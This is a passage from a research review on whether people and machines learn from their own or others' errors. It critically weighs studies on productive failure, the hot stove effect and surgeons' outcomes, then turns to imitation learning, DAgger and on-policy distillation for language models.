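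But hard questions also make doctors look more closely at the scan and practise finer distinctions, even when they answer correctly, because they must name and locate each bleed. Aliaga and colleagues calculate that the number of errors explains 87% of the benefit, but the difficulty of the questions largely determined how many errors doctors made, so the calculation can't separate the two effects. Comparing doctors within the hard-question group gives better evidence, because they all had the same questions. First-year doctors in that group made more errors than their senior colleagues and then scored higher on unfamiliar scans, whereas in the other two groups the more senior doctors did better. This fits the view that errors helped, though the comparison rests on about 15 doctors at each level.

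The trial also lost many participants, with 150 of 212 doctors completing the test. The completion rate was 80% in the explanation-only group but 64% and 68% in the two question groups. The most important comparison, between hard and easy questions, is least affected because those two groups lost similar shares of participants.

Aliaga and colleagues also cite a study in which error management training gave veterinary students no advantage in learning to read blood smears. All the students had received instruction before they practised, and the feedback was limited to whether they were right or wrong. Aliaga and colleagues suspect these conditions made error management training too similar to the method it was compared with, and the errors not informative enough.

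### Attempting a problem before the lesson

In error management training, learners have to work out the right procedure themselves. Productive failure, a classroom method that Manu Kapur developed, adds a lesson afterwards. Students, usually in groups, first try to solve a problem that requires a concept they have not studied, and come up with as many approaches as they can. They rarely find the standard solution. A teacher then explains the concept by comparing their attempts with that solution.

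For example, before teaching standard deviation, a teacher might ask the class which of two footballers is more consistent. One scored 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 goals in five seasons, and the other scored 4, 10, 10, 10 and 16. Both average 10. Some students may subtract the lowest score from the highest, which gives 12 for both players and misses the second player's three identical seasons. Others may add up the differences from the average, which come to zero for both because the positives and negatives cancel. The standard deviation is about 4.6 for the first player and 3.8 for the second. Students who have seen the other two measures fail are better prepared to understand why the formula uses every score and squares the differences.

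The failed measures work rather like the near misses in the previous section, and the standard solution serves as the correct example. Most studies compare this sequence with the usual one, in which the teacher explains the concept before students practise.

In *When Productive Failure Fails*, Sinha and Kapur (2019) counted 60 comparisons between students who tried a problem before instruction and students who were taught first. Those who tried the problem first did significantly better on conceptual understanding or transfer in 36 comparisons and significantly worse in seven, with no significant difference in 17. In the seven where they did worse, students never worked in groups and the teacher never built the lesson on their solutions. Most of the 36 where they did better included both group work and a lesson built on students' solutions.

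In a 2021 meta-analysis, the same two researchers combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Attempting the problem first gave students an average advantage of g = 0.36 in conceptual knowledge and transfer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51), but made no difference to how well they carried out procedures (g = −0.03). As with error management training, the benefit appeared on tests that require more than repeating a learned method. The advantage was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, when teachers followed the principles of productive failure closely.

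That last result is hard to interpret because the studies that followed the principles closely were mostly the less controlled ones. Experiments that randomly assigned students scored an average of 32% for following the principles, while studies that compared whole classes averaged 77%. In the whole-class studies, groups could also differ in their teachers or the help they received. The principles are also difficult to apply in some settings. *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) describes constraints at universities that make it harder to include features such as comparing students' own solutions.

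The advantage had two exceptions. Children in grades two to five did slightly better with instruction first, perhaps because they knew too little to make useful attempts. So did students learning skills meant to apply across subjects, such as changing one factor at a time in an experiment. The second exception matters because those skills are close to what this report calls judgment, although few studies covered them. Instruction first may have worked better for these skills because a student who runs a badly designed experiment still gets a result, and may not realise that anything went wrong. Sinha and Kapur make a similar point about tasks that give no explicit sign of failure, which matches Keith and Frese's suggestion about feedback.

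### Why the corrected estimate is higher

In the 2021 meta-analysis, correcting for publication bias raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.87. This is surprising, because publication bias usually means that unsuccessful studies are missing, so correcting for it should lower the average.

The explanation lies in the method, p-curve analysis. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, but most are very close to 0 if the effect is large. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect from the distribution of significant p-values alone, without knowing how many unsuccessful studies are missing.

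But the method also ignores the unsuccessful studies that researchers did publish. Suppose teaching this way has an effect of 0.8 in half of all schools and none in the other half, for an average of 0.4. If researchers run 50 studies in each half, with 50 students per group, about 49 studies in the first half will find a significant benefit, but only about one in the second half will. An analysis of those 50 significant results gives an estimate close to 0.8, which is accurate for the schools where the teaching works but twice the average across all schools.

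Sinha and Kapur considered their estimate of 0.87 robust because the results varied only moderately between studies. But they also argue that the method works better for some ages, subjects and classrooms than for others, and p-curve analysis overestimates the average when effects vary in this way. Their analysis implies that the comparisons had a 94% chance of detecting the effect, yet only 60% of those in their 2019 count were significantly positive. A separate check for missing small studies found no clear sign of publication bias. For a teacher, 0.36 is a better guide than 0.87 to what the method will achieve, though even 0.36 may be too high for a strictly controlled experiment.

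### Does the first attempt have to fail?

Students who attempt a problem first also recall what they already know and discover what they don't, and they may pay more attention to the lesson. If the benefit comes from failure itself, hints that make the first attempt easier should reduce it.

*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper from ETH Zürich, combines 118 comparisons of ways of preparing for a lesson. In some, both groups attempted a problem before the lesson, but only one received help. The difference slightly favoured help (g = −0.08, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.04), and a further analysis found a 99% probability that the true difference is smaller than 0.2. In the other comparisons, one group attempted a problem while the other prepared differently, for instance by studying solved examples. Problem-solving had an advantage of 0.22, but the interval from −0.06 to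 0.51 is too wide to show whether it is better.

The same paper gives another reason to distrust large corrections for publication bias. Its correction changes the comparison with helped students from −0.08 to 0.55 in favour of students without help. A true difference of that size is hard to reconcile with a 99% probability that the difference is below 0.2.

The uncorrected results suggest that unaided struggle is not essential. Failure may still be useful, because students given hints may also have failed, or the hints may have taught them something that made up for having fewer errors to learn from. Few studies of productive failure recorded how many students failed. Most of the evidence concerns whether students produced several solutions, which is a poor measure of failure because one of those solutions may be correct.

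What happens after an attempt may matter more than whether it fails. Sinha and Kapur discuss an experiment by Loibl and Leuders suggesting that students often do not examine their wrong solutions unless prompted. Students are more likely to remember what was wrong with their solution when a teacher asks them to compare it with the correct one. Sinha and Kapur see no reason to expect such students to gain from attempting the problem before the lesson rather than after it.

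## When do people learn only avoidance, or nothing, from an error?

In productive failure, a lesson follows the failed attempt, and in error management training, people can usually see on the screen that something has gone wrong. Everyday errors often come with neither a lesson nor a visible sign of the mistake. People who never find out about an error have no reason to change. Finding out can also be painful, and that may lead someone to give up something that was worth trying again.

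### Errors that nobody corrects

The early learning theorists Skinner and Albert Bandura assumed that making an error would entrench it. Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test that counts*, review the later evidence and find that whether an error persists depends on what happens next. People who get a test question wrong and receive no correction rarely answer it correctly on a retest. Searching for an answer also does little good unless the person eventually finds it or is given it. Metcalfe and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which students who had to discover ideas without help had limited success, while those who also got help, such as worked examples, did better than students who received explicit instruction.

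People may learn only from the correction, though, and nothing from the error itself. Butowska-Buczyńska, Hanczakowski and Zawadzka (2024), in *Errorful learning of trivia questions and answers*, tested this with questions such as "What is the world's tallest grass?" (bamboo). In the first of five experiments, 40 adults learned some answers by guessing for eight seconds and then seeing the answer for five. They learned others by reading the question and answer together for either five or 13 seconds. Later they recalled 83% of the answers they had first guessed wrongly, 77% of those they had read for five seconds, and 83% of those they had read for 13 seconds. Guessing wrongly and then seeing the answer therefore helped recall no more than reading for the same total time.

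In a later experiment, recall was 63% after guessing at the question itself, 57% after brief reading, and 56% after first guessing at a related question. Butowska-Buczyńska and colleagues conclude that people benefit from the extra time they spend thinking about a question rather than from getting it wrong.

Guessing does help people remember pairs of loosely related words, such as "pond" and "frog", even when study time is equal. The leading explanation is that a guess brings related ideas to mind, and the right answer is easier to remember if it is among them. This would also explain why people who guess the meanings of foreign words remember the translations worse than people who just read them, since a beginner's guess about an unknown word brings nothing relevant to mind.

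All these tests repeated the original questions, which is the weakest test of transfer. Metcalfe and colleagues' own study used new questions, in a mathematics exam. Over 16 after-school sessions, four experienced teachers prepared 177 eighth-grade students in New York for a state algebra exam. For half of the material, the teachers gave eight sessions of explicit instruction. For the other half, students took four short tests, and after each one the teachers spent a session on the errors their students had made. Scores rose by 12.7 percentage points on the material taught by explicit instruction and by 10.6 points on that taught through errors. The difference was not statistically significant.

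The teachers achieved the second result with three hours of teaching instead of six, so students gained 3.5 points per hour of teaching rather than 2.1. However, taking a test is itself good practice, and students attended eight sessions either way, so although the method saved teachers' time, there is no sign that it saved students' time.

The results also depended on the teacher. All four teachers' students made similar gains per hour from explicit instruction, but when the teachers taught through errors, one teacher's students gained much more than before and another's gained no more. Video recordings showed that both teachers concentrated on their students' most common errors. The less successful one mostly explained how to reach the right answer, while the more successful one spent about as much time discussing with students why they had gone wrong.

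Across all the students, gains were larger when teachers spent more time in such discussions of a student's own errors. Discussing only the correct method made no difference, and lecturing about errors was associated with smaller gains. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four teachers and the teaching styles were not assigned at random. Metcalfe and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. But the result fits Hattie and Timperley's distinction between feedback on an answer and feedback on the process behind it.

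### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Because the cat avoids all stove lids, it never learns that cold ones are safe. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

The effect can occur without pain or fear. Suppose a learner can choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so both average 0. The learner keeps choosing the risky option until its average payoff so far falls below 0, then never chooses it again.

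Half of all learners lose on the first trial and quit. The other half have won 1, and the second trial takes their total to 2 or 0, so nobody quits. On the third trial, half of those at 0 lose and quit. They make up an eighth of all learners, so 3/8 remain. After ten trials, the share still trying the risky option is the number of ways to choose five trials out of ten (252) divided by the number of possible sequences of wins and losses (1,024), or about 25%. After 100 trials, it is 8%.

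After ten trials, three-quarters of learners believe that the risky option is worse than the safe one. The average estimate of its value across all learners is −0.49, while the true value is 0. Learners who are lucky at first overestimate the risky option, but not for long, because they keep trying it and their average tends to drift back towards 0.

If learners who quit could still see what the risky option would have paid, 38% of all learners would have an average below 0 after ten trials and 38% would have one above 0, so their errors would cancel out. Since every learner calculates the average correctly, the bias comes from the missing information.

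In this example, a learner who avoids the risky option loses nothing, because the two options are equally good. But if the risky option paid +1 on 60% of trials, it would be worth 0.2 per trial on average, and two-thirds of learners would still eventually abandon it.

Denrell and March conclude that learning from results creates a bias against risky or new options. Slower learning and less reliable memory reduce the bias, but they also make people more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

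A learner who merely tries the disappointing option less often has the same problem. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the payoffs follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the learner's final average is −0.14, and that average will be negative 59% of the time. This happens because the first two samples make up two thirds of the observations after a bad start but only a sixth after a good one. Similarly, someone who has stopped trusting strangers gets few chances to find out that they are trustworthy, and Denrell notes that other researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

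Avoidance can also keep people from correcting a rule that is only partly right. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call a false belief that persists despite long experience a "learning trap". Slides published by the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) summarise one of their tasks, in which people repeatedly decide whether to open a package. They lose 1 for opening a blue square package, gain 1 for opening any other, and get 0 for leaving a package shut.

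A person who loses by opening a blue square package may conclude that all blue packages are bad. That person then never opens the good blue packages, so nothing contradicts the rule. If the four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, avoiding everything blue earns 0.5 per package on average, while avoiding only blue squares would earn 0.75. A supervisor who counted errors would miss this difference, because the person never loses again.

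People who saw results only for the packages they opened mostly chose as if only one feature mattered, while people who saw results for every package mostly chose as if both did. Rich and Gureckis found that people kept falling into the trap despite several measures meant to help. According to *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (2024), watching another person's choices helped trapped learners escape in two of three experiments, but they struggled to learn from partners who followed poor rules.

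False impressions don't always last. In the first experiment of *The road not taken*, about 300 people wrongly came to believe that the option they had seen most often was associated with the most frequent outcome. This belief affected their first choices, but after they had sampled freely for a while, their estimates were close to the truth.

More information is not always enough for people to learn from an error. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two experiments, each with 20 people, on how people learn from the results of options they chose and options they rejected. The participants tended to discard information suggesting that they had made a mistake.

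### Do people learn less from failure than from success?

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) argue in *Not Learning From Failure* that people often ignore their failures because failing threatens their ego. In five studies with 1,674 people, participants answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they were right or wrong. With only two options, participants who were told they were wrong could infer the right answer, so they had as much information as those who were told they were right.

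An article from Chicago Booth, where both researchers worked, reports some of the results. Telemarketers took a quiz about customer service, with questions like whether poor service costs US companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. Half received feedback on their correct answers and half on their wrong ones. On a later test, the first group scored 62% and the second 48%. Other participants, who guessed the meanings of symbols in an unfamiliar script, scored 80% after success and 59% after failure.

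People who had failed also reported lower self-esteem and remembered fewer of their own answers. When they watched someone else do the task, they learned as much from that person's failures as from successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach take this as evidence that people can learn from failure but stop paying attention when the failure is their own.

Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, found a serious problem with the symbol task. Participants first guess which of two symbols means "bird" and are told "correct" or "incorrect" regardless of their guess. The test then asks which of the same two symbols means a non-living object. If a participant picked symbol A for the bird, the object must be B after "correct" feedback and A after "incorrect" feedback.

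Suppose a participant takes in none of the feedback and still thinks that A looks like a bird. They will choose B for the object in both cases, and the researchers will mark this answer right after success and wrong after failure. If people learn from half of the feedback in both conditions, and 70% of their remaining answers are consistent with their first guess, they will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% after success and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% after failure. These scores reproduce the 20-point gap with no difference in learning.

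Spiller then gave 395 people the task without feedback and randomly labelled them "success" or "failure" afterwards. The "success" group scored 86% and the "failure" group 11%. In another experiment, this time with real feedback, Spiller chose symbols that led people to repeat their first answer instead of switching, and people then appeared to learn less from success. Tuning out after failure can't explain that reversal. The telemarketer quiz may have a similar flaw, because anyone who ignored the feedback and repeated their answers would score well after success and poorly after failure.

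The published *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"* accepts that consistency explains the results in some versions of the task but denies that it explains the original results. It argues that some forms of consistency require people to stick with their first intuition instead of updating on new information, and that this assumption does not apply to the original task. But Spiller's explanation requires only that some people miss the feedback, and those people have no new information to update on.

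Before this dispute, *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing and by Corrective Feedback* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) repeated the symbol task with 520 people recruited online. It tested whether the gap would shrink if people could lose money for wrong answers instead of earning it for right ones, or if they also saw the correct answer. Each row of the table covers 130 people.

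| Condition | Score after failure | Score after success |
|---|---|---|
| Money gained for right answers | 52% | 88% |
| Same payments, described as losses for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| "Correct" or "incorrect" only | 62% | 86% |
| Correct answer also shown | 75% | 85% |

Keith and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in the second and fourth rows, but gaps of nine or ten points remained, though they were not statistically significant. People never did better after failure than after success. There was only weak evidence that the gap shrank at all with corrective feedback.

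The first two rows also fit poorly with Spiller's explanation. If people learned equally from success and failure, then among those who had not learned, merely describing the payments as losses would have to lower the proportion of consistent answers from about 80% to 59%. It is not obvious why the wording would have that effect, but it could easily make people pay more attention to their failures.

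In *Learning from failure*, Gok and Fyfe (2024) again found lower scores after failure in three of six experiments. The gap is reproducible, but the task had the same scoring problem, so repeating it can't show what causes the gap.

*Feedback Valence Affects Auditory Perceptual Learning Independently of Feedback Probability* tested a similar idea without that problem. Ninety-nine listeners practised hearing small differences in pitch. Some received only positive feedback and others only negative. How often the feedback came also varied, so either kind could suggest that a listener was doing well or badly. Positive feedback led to more learning than negative feedback. But listeners also learned more when the feedback suggested that they were doing badly, and the only group to improve significantly received positive feedback 10% of the time.

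### The case for preventing errors

Errorless motor learning starts with a physical task so easy that beginners rarely fail, then gradually makes it harder. A golfer might first putt from very close to the hole, then slowly move back.

The theory behind it is that each error leads a beginner to test another conscious rule, and these rules take up working memory, the limited capacity for holding things in mind. After missing a putt, for example, a beginner may suspect loose wrists, tighten them on the next attempt and see what happens. Beginners who seldom miss test fewer rules, so they should control the movement more automatically and perform better when they have to do something else at the same time. In error management training, by contrast, errors are supposed to help by making people think about what they are doing.

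*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) compared errorless practice with practice that allowed errors. It included 31 experiments with 1,509 people, though each average used only some of the experiments. Positive numbers in the table favour errorless practice.

| Measure and learners | Experiments | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
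| Success rate, everyone | 14 | 0.51 | −0.31 to 1.32 |
| Success rate, young adults | 7 | −0.06 | −1.38 to 1.25 |
| Success rate, people with impairments | 4 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 1.17 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 8 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.59 |
| Accuracy, without the two studies most at risk of bias | 6 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.55 |
| Accuracy, children | 4 | 0.66 | 0.18 to 1.13 |
| Accuracy, people with impairments | 3 | 0.87 | 0.27 to 1.47 |

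(The abstract misprints the first figure as 0.0506.) The impairments included autism, intellectual disability and the loss of a lower leg. Learners with these impairments benefited most consistently, while young adults showed no clear benefit on either measure. Results for success rates varied so much that the researchers calculated a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −2.54 to 3.57. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

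The benefit for children is less general than it looks, because three of the four studies of children's accuracy involved children with autism or an intellectual disability. These three studies also make up the last row of the table. In one of them, the comparison group learned golf putting from explicit instructions, so the groups differed in more than how many errors they made.

None of these averages measures transfer, because the researchers left out transfer tests. They also left out tests with a second task, so the averages don't test the theory's main prediction. They combined tests taken straight after practice with later ones, so there is no separate figure for retention.

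Some individual studies do cover these outcomes. In one that Wong and colleagues list, 30 young adults learned to throw darts, and those who practised with few errors were more accurate on retention and transfer tests (d = 0.42). In *Motor learning in golf*, Barzyk and Gruber (2024) reviewed 52 randomised trials that included a retention or transfer test, and concluded that errorless learning did better than the methods it was compared with. But most of the trials involved beginners making simple putts, and more than half were too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for. Putting from a new distance is also similar to the original task.

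### Which errors are worth making?

Errors are riskier for people who can't later tell them apart from the right answer. Telling them apart takes episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which usually weakens with age. Even so, in *Testing before learning*, Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia (2025) found that healthy older adults remembered word pairs better when they guessed before seeing the answer than when they copied the pair. Across their experiments, people seldom repeated their old errors on the final test. Errors may be more of a problem for people with damaged memory. In a trial listed by Wong and colleagues, 33 stroke patients relearned tasks such as putting on a sock, and those with impaired memory retained more after errorless practice than after trial and error.

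An error is most likely to help people with normal memory when they know enough to make a relevant attempt, receive a correction afterward, and work out why the attempt failed. The evidence for the last condition is the weakest because it comes mainly from four teachers in one school. Preventing errors makes more sense when someone has to learn a fixed movement, especially someone with an impairment, or when a single failure would do serious damage.

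People are likely to learn only avoidance when an error is serious enough to stop them trying again and they can't see what they are missing. Trainers can change both conditions. For example, an office trainee who has deleted a client's file could practise on a copy of the folder, where another error would do no harm and the trainee could see when the command they used is safe.

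## Does the error have to be the learner's own?

An office trainee can read about a colleague's mistake faster than they can practise on a copy of a client's folder. If trainees learned as much from reading, employers could replace the practice with written accounts of past mistakes. If the same were true of AI models, developers could train many of them on one shared collection of mistakes.

### Errors made on purpose

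Wong's experiments on deliberate errors tested first whether making errors helps, and then whether correcting someone else's errors helps as much. In each of the three experiments, 40 undergraduates at the National University of Singapore studied two 320-word texts, one about cyclones and one about vaccines, using a different method for each. They had 25 minutes per text to work through its 20 sentences.

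In one method, students wrote each sentence with a believable error, then crossed it out and wrote in the correct words. In the practice round, for example, they might change "Bats are mammals that fly" to "Bats are birds that fly" before correcting it. In the first two experiments, the other method had students replace a term with a correct description, such as "warm-blooded animals with fur", and then add the original term. In the third, it had them correct another student's error in every sentence and then reword the sentence correctly.

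| Experiment | Test | After own deliberate errors | After the other method | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideas recalled, out of 45 | 11.60 | 9.13 (correct rewording) | 0.47 |
| 2 | Far transfer, out of 4 | 2.85 | 2.23 (correct rewording) | 0.49 |
| 3 | Far transfer, out of 4 | 2.80 | 2.03 (correcting another student's errors) | 0.61 |

In one far-transfer question, students read that foresters burn dry bush to prevent wildfires, on the same principle as inoculation, and were asked how this works. To earn the point, they had to explain that small controlled fires remove the fuel for a large one. The subject is new, which puts the question on the fourth rung of the ladder. But the solution has the same structure as the one in the text, so answering correctly would be analogical transfer even without the hint about inoculation.

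Better memory could account for much of the advantage. Students who have forgotten how inoculation works can't apply it to forests, and deliberate errors improved recall about as much as they improved transfer. Wong acknowledges that the experiments can't separate remembering an idea from applying it.

In Wong's third experiment, students corrected errors that other students had invented in the second. The students who invented the errors did better on the transfer test than those who corrected them (d = 0.83). Correcting another student's errors also gave no advantage over the correct rewording in the second experiment. However, the students who received errors had more to do in the same 25 minutes, and nobody asked them to explain why the errors were wrong.

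A deliberate error is also very different from an honest mistake. The students had the correct text in front of them, so they had no false belief to give up. To invent a believable error, they had to think about which details made the sentence true. Inventing errors this way is closer to building one's own near misses than to learning from failure.

The samples were small, and all 120 students came from one laboratory's experiments. They took the tests soon after studying, so nobody knows whether the advantage lasts. Most students in the second experiment didn't notice the advantage. Of the 40, 34 rated correct rewording as at least equally effective, although only six had scored higher with it.

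### Honest mistakes

Metcalfe and Xu (2017), in *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, studied unintended mistakes. In three experiments with about 30 people each, the experimenter put general-knowledge questions to groups of three on a video call. One person had to answer each question while the other two listened, and then everyone heard the correct answer.

When the experimenter asked someone a question, that person was more likely than the listeners to remember the answer on a later test. People who answered wrongly usually remembered the correction better than the listeners did (d = 0.55 after a week in the second experiment). In the second and third experiments, people who gave no answer had no such advantage. Listeners heard the correction at the same moment, so extra study time can't explain the difference.

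The experimenters randomly assigned who had to answer, but they couldn't control who answered wrongly. People are more likely to offer a guess when they know something about the subject, and that knowledge could also help them remember the correction. The test also repeated the original questions, so it measured memory rather than transfer.

Metcalfe and Xu tried to get the listeners to think of answers too by asking the question before naming the person who had to respond. This seemed to help listeners slightly on an immediate test but not on one a week later.

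In *Productive versus vicarious failure*, however, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2022) found that students who were first shown another student's attempts at a problem were as well prepared for the lesson that followed as students who had attempted the problem themselves. Wong cites a 2014 study by Kapur that found it better for students to attempt problems themselves than to evaluate their peers' attempts, so the question remains open even in research on productive failure.

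### What people learn from other people's errors

Learners may benefit from another person's error, even if making the error themselves would help more. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers on experiments that compared studying examples containing errors with studying correct examples or solving problems. Studying the examples with errors had an average advantage of g = 0.136, which puts the average learner who did so ahead of about 55% of the comparison group.

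The benefit was larger when learners were given an explanation of the error or prompted to explain it themselves. Wong's students had neither when they corrected their peers' errors, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. Wong also cites research by Große and Renkl suggesting that people who know little about a subject learn more from correct solutions alone, while those who know more benefit from a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

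The meta-analysis doesn't show whether people learn more from their own errors than from someone else's. Some learners in the comparison groups probably made errors while solving problems, but the average combines them with learners who saw only correct examples. The difference between 0.136 and Wong's 0.61 doesn't mean that one's own errors are four times as useful.

*Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) tested error stories on 59 experienced firefighters training to command at incidents. One group studied cases in which commanders made errors with severe consequences. The other studied the same incidents managed without errors. The results gave "some support" to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes. A fire commander's practical alternative to learning from a story may be learning from a real disaster,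 so even a modest benefit could be worth having. However, the experiment had no group that learned from its own errors.

### When a patient dies

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found that heart surgeons seemed to learn from their colleagues' failures but not from their own. They analysed 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009 in which 71 surgeons in Massachusetts used a new technique for bypassing blocked arteries while the heart keeps beating. The study counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened about 3% of the time.

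After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, surgeons, hospitals and dates, each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with 19% higher odds that the next patient would die. Each death among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital was associated with 3.5% lower odds, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. For a patient with a 3% risk of dying, one more earlier death among the surgeon's own patients would correspond to a risk of about 3.5%, and one more among a colleague's patients to about 2.9%.

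KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, but blame a colleague's failure on something the colleague did. Blaming the colleague's action gives a surgeon something specific to avoid. But the data don't record what surgeons thought or how much they knew about one another's operations. A hospital may also tighten its procedures after a death, which could improve other surgeons' results even if they learned nothing.

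Patient deaths may also have accumulated and then continued because some surgeons began to take harder cases. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, but they couldn't rule out risks that the records missed.

Surgeons with more past successes appeared to do better after a failure. The estimates imply that another failure would be associated with better results only after about 276 successes. That is three times the 92 operations the average surgeon performed during the study, so the benefit would apply only to the busiest surgeons.

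Concerns about Francesca Gino's joint work are a further reason for caution. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research*, a group of her co-authors started the Many Co-Authors project to help address these concerns. The project collects information on where the data came from for every article she co-authored, so a paper's inclusion is not evidence that its data are unsound.

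A larger study, *Giving up learning from failures* (Lee and Park, 2024), is less discouraging. It examined more than 300 heart surgeons in California. Davis's summary, *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, reports that surgeons' results improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse, though the decline came later for surgeons with elite training or certified expertise. Lee and Park propose that each failure gives a surgeon more to learn from but reduces the motivation to learn. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures harmed performance in heart surgery, but less so in teams whose members knew each other well.

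These findings can be compatible with Wong's. A surgeon whose patient has died may have reason to feel ashamed and to make excuses, while a student who invents an error about bats has no reason to do either. People may learn more from their own errors only when little is at stake for them, but none of these studies tested this by varying the stakes.

### What an expert's example leaves out

There is a mathematical reason to train a machine that learns by imitation on its own errors. Recordings of an expert driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the expert rarely goes there. A program trained on these recordings will eventually drift into a situation that its training didn't cover. Another driver's errors would help only if they led to similar situations.

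*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much this can matter. Suppose a task has T steps, each scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A learner trained only on the expert's actions makes the wrong choice in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters.

If T is 50 and ε is 0.001, the learner would make 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 errors per run in those situations. In the worst case, all the errors happen at the first step, so the learner has a 5% chance of going wrong immediately. If it never recovers, it then loses all 50 steps, and its average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. In general:

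extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

If errors were spread evenly over the run, they would happen halfway through on average and the loss would be about half as large, but it would still grow with the square of the task's length.

Now suppose that an expert corrects the learner in the situations the learner itself reaches, until its error rate there is ε. Let u be the most that one error can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the learner performs the first few steps of a run and the expert performs the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds to the cost only if the learner makes an error at that step. This happens with an average probability of ε and adds at most u. It takes T such moves to get from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone, so:

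extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

With u = 1, this is 1 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, a fiftieth of the earlier figure.

The value of u depends on whether an expert could recover from the error. If the cost only counts wrong choices, u is at most 1, because the expert makes no more mistakes after taking over. If the car has gone off a cliff, the expert can't help, and u may be as high as 50. The limit is then 2.5 again, and correcting the learner in its own situations gives no better guarantee.

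The comparison also assumes that the error rate in situations the expert encounters equals the rate in situations the learner reaches, which may be more varied and harder to handle. But even if the learner made errors ten times as often in its own situations, the limit with u = 1 would be 0.5. Both formulas give upper limits, so a particular learner may do much better than either.

Ross and colleagues turned the idea into a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The developers add these answers to the earlier recordings, retrain the learner on the whole collection, and repeat. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

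In this method, an error is useful because it leads the learner into a situation where it needs instruction. The learner receives no penalty for the error and doesn't need to detect it. This mechanism can't explain why Wong's students benefited, since writing a false sentence about bats doesn't put anyone in a new situation. People and machines may both gain from their own errors, but for different reasons.

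### Correcting a language model's own text

A language model can drift in the same way, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues. Researchers use the term exposure bias for the mismatch between training on text from other sources and continuing text the model wrote itself.

Suppose a program that can write only A or B must write the letter A 50 times, and has learned to copy the previous letter. It miscopies one letter in a thousand on average. During training, the previous letter is always correct, so the program averages 0.05 errors per 50 letters. When it writes alone, one slip makes every later letter wrong until a second slip reverses the first. The average rises to 1.23 errors, calculated from a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues quote. If somebody corrected the program after its own slips, it could learn to look back at the instruction instead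 of the previous letter, and each slip would then make only one letter wrong.

*A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training a model on a fixed set of expert answers does not teach it to recover after it departs from them. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) extends the T² argument to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate text written by a teacher model. But the worst-case bound, T²ε, is uninformative for long answers. With 5,000 tokens (T) and an error rate (ε) of 0.001, the bound is 25,000 wrong tokens, more than the answer contains.

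On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, which provides guidance only on the teacher's text, and with reinforcement learning based on a reward alone, which provides no token-by-token feedback. An early paper on the method, cited in *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is subtitled "Learning from self-generated mistakes".

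*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common form of the loss:

loss = average of log(P_student(x) / P_teacher(x)) over texts x written by the student

For example, a teacher might use method A 49.5% of the time, use method B 49.5% of the time, and make a particular error 1% of the time. A student that uses method A half the time and makes the error half the time has a loss of 1.96. A student that always uses method A has a loss of only 0.70, even though it has never learned method B. Training therefore strongly discourages the error but does little directly to help the student discover a good method it never tries. This resembles the hot stove effect, in which people learn nothing about the options they avoid. A student trained on the teacher's text would see method B about half the time.

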